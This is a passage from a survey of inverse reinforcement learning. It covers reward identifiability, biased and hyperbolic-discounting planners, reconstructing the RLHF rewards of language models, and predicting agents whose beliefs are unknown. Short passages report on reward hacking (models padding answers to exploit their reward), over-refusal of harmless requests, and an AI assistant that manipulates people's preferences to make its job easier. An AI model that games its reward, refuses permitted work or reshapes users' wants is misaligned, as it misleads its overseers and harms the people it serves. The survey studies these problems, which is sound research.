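γ × R × D / (1 − γ)²

where R is the size of the largest true reward and D is the largest difference between the two transition functions for any state and action, adding up the absolute differences over next states. If actions in the two-state example have the opposite effect 1 per cent of the time in one of the environments, D is 0.02. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 1.8, while returns range from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 198, which says nothing because no return can exceed 100.

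This bound concerns the learned policy's return in one known environment, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. The inferred reward could still rank other policies wrongly.

Sometimes no policy available to the learner can match how often the expert visited each state, for instance if the expert drove a car that turns more sharply than the learner's. Viano and colleagues give a matrix-rank test for whether a matching policy exists, and present it as necessary and sufficient. But the test checks only that certain equations have a solution, and that solution may contain negative probabilities, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a matching policy exists.

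They also propose an algorithm that prepares the learner for a mismatch. During training, an imaginary opponent controls the actions for a fixed share of the time and tries to make the outcome as bad as possible, while the learner still tries to match the expert's visits. In their experiments with finite and continuous problems, this method performed more consistently than standard MCE IRL when the transitions differed. The analyst has to choose the opponent's share of control, which means guessing how large the mismatch might be.

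### Experiments with biased planners

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much it matters to know an expert's biases. They simulated experts with various kinds of irrationality, modelled as changes to the Bellman equations, in random MDPs and a driving environment. They then inferred each expert's reward twice, once with the correct model of its bias and once assuming it was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. With the correct model, some biases made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. These differences were small compared with the damage from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality.

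One of their examples is a grid with a reward near the bottom and another at the top. An expert that plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the top reward, so it heads for the bottom one however large the top one is. A Boltzmann-rational expert would make that choice only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore mistakes the expert's short planning horizon for a lack of interest in the top reward.

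An irrational expert can reveal more than an optimal one if the analyst knows its bias, because it may act differently under rewards for which an optimal expert would act the same way. In these experiments, the correct model included the type and strength of the bias. An analyst studying real people would have to learn both from some other source.

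## What follows for inferring the goals of people and AI systems?

An analyst can't separate a person's reward function from their biases using behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

### Any reward fits if the planner is unknown

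Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a planner, where the planner is a behavioural model that includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the analyst knows the policy and the environment exactly, but not the planner, and ask which reward-planner pairs produce that policy.

Every possible reward belongs to at least one such pair, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The table lists five pairs for the agent in the two-state example that goes to state 2 and stays there.

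| Planner | Reward | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for the others | Likes those actions for their own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for the others | Always does what it likes least |
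| Maximises the return | 1 in state 2, 0 in state 1 | Wants to be in state 2 |
| Minimises the return | −1 in state 2, 0 in state 1 | Wants to avoid state 2 and always fails |

Watching the agent in a second environment can rule out some of these pairs, such as the one in which it likes its actions for their own sake. But the last two pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment, because minimising the return under −r is the same as maximising it under r. The experiments Amin and Singh designed can't distinguish them either.

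For any policy a helper follows on the person's behalf, the loss under r and the loss under −r add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under r, so one of them must be at least half the gap. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can be as large as 20, so a helper who can't rule out any reward risks a loss of at least 10.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the intended pair

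When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying a planner to its reward takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes little code, so the intended pair is about as complex as its opposite.

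These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, can be written in little code.

They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The intended pair has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which cultures and individuals disagree about. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours a wrong answer. Even without it, simplicity would fail to select the intended pair, because the degenerate pairs and the opposite pair would be about as simple.

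Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Counting a program's running time still leaves the planner that ignores the reward among the simplest explanations. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a planner that looks only at immediate rewards.

### Assumptions that could narrow the choice

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the argument applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them will be enough to infer the rest from data.

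In the two-state example, suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the agent does better than it would by choosing at random. Then r₂ must be greater than r₁, which is almost exactly what we learned by assuming that the agent was optimal. But the second assumption is false for someone whose habits leave them worse off than choosing at random would. Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the problem, because even the order of survey questions can change their answers.

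Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks with a known reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored this in 2019, along with a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The first method requires the analyst to assume that the person wants only the official reward in those tasks and plans the same way elsewhere. Someone who looks two moves ahead in a puzzle may plan differently for retirement. The second method favours the intended pair of planner and reward over its opposite, but only because the analyst has assumed that people are roughly rational.

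Richer data could include the process that produces the behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think her cards are probably better, or want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confident play that his cards are better. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, the analyst might be able to tell from its code whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, the analyst has to know what the variables in the code stand for, and the equivalent is much harder to establish for a human brain.

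The choice of planner also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI system shows manipulative advertisements to someone, who then buys the product. The advertisements may have made them want it, or may have overridden their judgement without changing what they want. An assistant that accepts the first explanation can make its job easier by giving people preferences that are easy to satisfy.

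### People whose plans change over time

Psychologists have a specific alternative to the standard assumption about one part of the planner, its discounting. The standard assumption is that people weight a reward t steps away by γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who use other weights. The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), which many behavioural studies find fits people better.

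Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds as time passes. In the paper's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the later benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with this. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, but goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never joins. The same reward and discount function therefore lead to three different behaviours, and Skalse and Abate leave open which model fits people best.

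The choices of a noisy naive or sophisticated person provably determine the reward up to a counterpart of potential shaping, which shifts all the action values in a state equally. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the same person in the same environment, but it matters to an adviser who wants to know what the person would do if they discounted exponentially and so never changed their mind. In any episodic environment where the person's choices affect the chance of reaching some later state, for every true reward there is another that fits the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This is guaranteed unless the exponential discount factor γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step, and even then it happens in some environments.

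The alternative rewards don't need to be extreme. In the gym example, these two rewards fit the choices of a noisy naive person with β = 1 equally well:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the naive person joins | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that they exercise after joining | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan with exponential discounting and γ = 0.9 | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

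Under reward A, the person wants the benefits of exercise and would welcome help sticking to the plan. Under reward B, they enjoy joining and get nothing from exercise. An adviser who knows exactly how the person discounts still can't tell from these choices which reward is right.

The theorems cover only tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so returns in an endless task could be infinite.

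### Reconstructing the rewards of language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Outsiders can usually see the responses but not the reward model, so several groups have tried to reconstruct it from the language model's behaviour.

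RLHF has a structure that makes this easier than most IRL problems. The usual objective is the expected reward minus α times the KL divergence from the original model. This is a one-step version of an LMDP, with the original model π₀ as the passive dynamics. If training finds the best policy π, the reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x,y) = α log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt. Nothing happens after the response, so the reward can't be confused with the value of what follows. The only remaining freedom is a constant for each prompt.

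*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a method that needs only samples of responses. The method trains a network to pick out the RLHF-trained model's response from a group in which the others come from the original model. The proof assumes, among other things, an exact optimum and α = 1. If α is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

However, the formula gives a reward for almost any two models, even if the second was not produced by RLHF but only learned to imitate a collection of polite letters. Like the log-policy reward, this reward describes how the behaviour changed. It is the reward used in training only if training maximised this objective. Beigi and colleagues aim for a reward that explains the change in behaviour, which is not necessarily the original reward.

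Beigi and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B as the original model and five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 0.89 as the minimum.) The two rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way 84 to 88 per cent of the time. They then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to those of the original RLHF-trained models in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that the reconstructed rewards can reproduce the behaviour when training starts from the same model with the same settings.

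Beigi and colleagues also look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, for instance by padding its answers. They split the reconstructed reward into features and flag those whose contribution is unusually large in known examples of hacking. Penalising these features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. But they flag features by comparing responses to different prompts, so the results may depend on f(x), which behaviour doesn't determine.

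### Toxicity experiments on small models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) use an older approach that looks for a reward separating good responses from bad ones by a wide margin. They trained Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language. The rewards reconstructed from these models classified text as toxic or not with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy.

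These figures don't show that the method recovered the reward used in training. The good examples were non-toxic responses from the trained model and the bad ones were toxic responses from the original model, so the choice of examples already directed the method towards toxicity. The reconstructed rewards also classified the text slightly better than the true reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it.

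In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs of responses that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They tested this on four models with 135 to 410 million parameters. After further training with the resulting reward, about 6 per cent of a model's responses were toxic, compared with 9 per cent with the reward from standard IRL and 4 per cent with the true reward.

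The method is useful in practice, but Patel and colleagues' theorem gives little support for their claim that it provably reduces non-identifiability. In the margin-based version, they require a larger reward gap between the two responses in difficult pairs, which leaves fewer feasible rewards. But any reward that met the old requirement also meets the new one if it is multiplied by a large enough number. For example, requiring a gap of 2 instead of 1 excludes a reward with a gap of 1 but not its double, which ranks all responses identically. The stricter requirement therefore removes almost no ambiguity that matters.

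The experiments also show that a reward can classify better while being less faithful. These are the results on Pythia-410M for the versions based on maximum entropy:

| Method | Classification score (F1, higher is better) | STARC distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

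The paper's text says the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, but the reported numbers show the opposite. The reward became more faithful only when the researchers supplied labels, which an auditor of an unknown model might not have.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how much weight a language model's choices give to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two in a certain way. The language model chooses which of eight phrases a speaker would use to tell someone about, for example, a bad cake. Language models that reason before answering gave more weight to being informative, and instructions to be kind or informative shifted the weights in the expected directions. Because the psychological model fixes both the planner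 and the list of possible goals, a few weights are enough to describe the behaviour. The fitted weights predicted new choices better than random weights did, but a different list of goals might predict them equally well.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Knowing an AI system's correct reward function may not be enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on what the system expects its actions to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility but not its world model, the causal model that guides its decisions. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

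In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. During training, 40 per cent of patients have a particular blood pressure level. Developers then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that always produces this level. Two world models fit everything observed in training but disagree about these new patients:

| World model | Chance of a good outcome with treatment 0 | Chance of a good outcome with treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
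|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after such a change. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the following two proportions from training add up to more than 1:

- patients given treatment 1 who had the blood pressure level and a good outcome
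- patients given treatment 0 who had the level and a bad outcome

Here the two proportions are 0.4 and 0.2. The observer doesn't know how the other patients would have responded at that blood pressure level, so in the worst case treatment 1 would have failed for all of them and treatment 0 would have worked. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, each proportion is at most the share of patients with that level. A firm prediction is therefore possible only if more than half of the patients already had that level.

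Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but not how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

The bounds widen if the utility is also uncertain. In the medical example, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is −0.4 when the observer knows the utility. If the AI has its own goal, which is met in at least 90 per cent of the cases with a good outcome, the bound falls to −0.64. If there is no known link between the two goals, the bound falls to −1 and gives no information.

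### Copying, predicting and stating values

The Danish study of car taxes illustrates the difference between predicting behaviour and saying what people value. Rawat and Rust report its conclusion that Denmark could increase revenue, reduce carbon emissions and make most citizens better off by cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel. After such a reform, the government could check the effects on revenue and emissions, but not in the same way whether people were better off, because that depends on which of the rewards that fit their behaviour is the right one.

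The table shows how the main kinds of ambiguity affect three possible aims.

| What behaviour leaves open | Copying the agent in the same setting | Predicting it in a new setting | Stating what it values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Can mislead if the discount factor changes or the reward has the form r(s,a) | Can reverse which state seems better |
| S'-redistribution | Harmless | Can mislead if the transitions change | Can reverse which outcome seems better |
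| A constant for each prompt | Harmless | Harmless unless the model can choose its prompts | Rules out comparisons between prompts |
| The agent's beliefs | Harmless | Can mislead even if the reward is right | Can make a mistake look like a preference |
| The opposite planner and reward | Harmless | Harmless | Reverses every preference |

The theorems about changed transitions and discount factors, and the bounds of Bellot and colleagues, apply to predicting what an agent will do. Inferring what the agent values raises a further problem, described by Armstrong and Mindermann, that better predictions can't solve. Even if we could predict a person's behaviour correctly in every environment, our evidence would equally support the view that they want what they get and the view that they want the opposite and always fail. We reject the second explanation because we assume that people are at least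 roughly competent at pursuing their goals.
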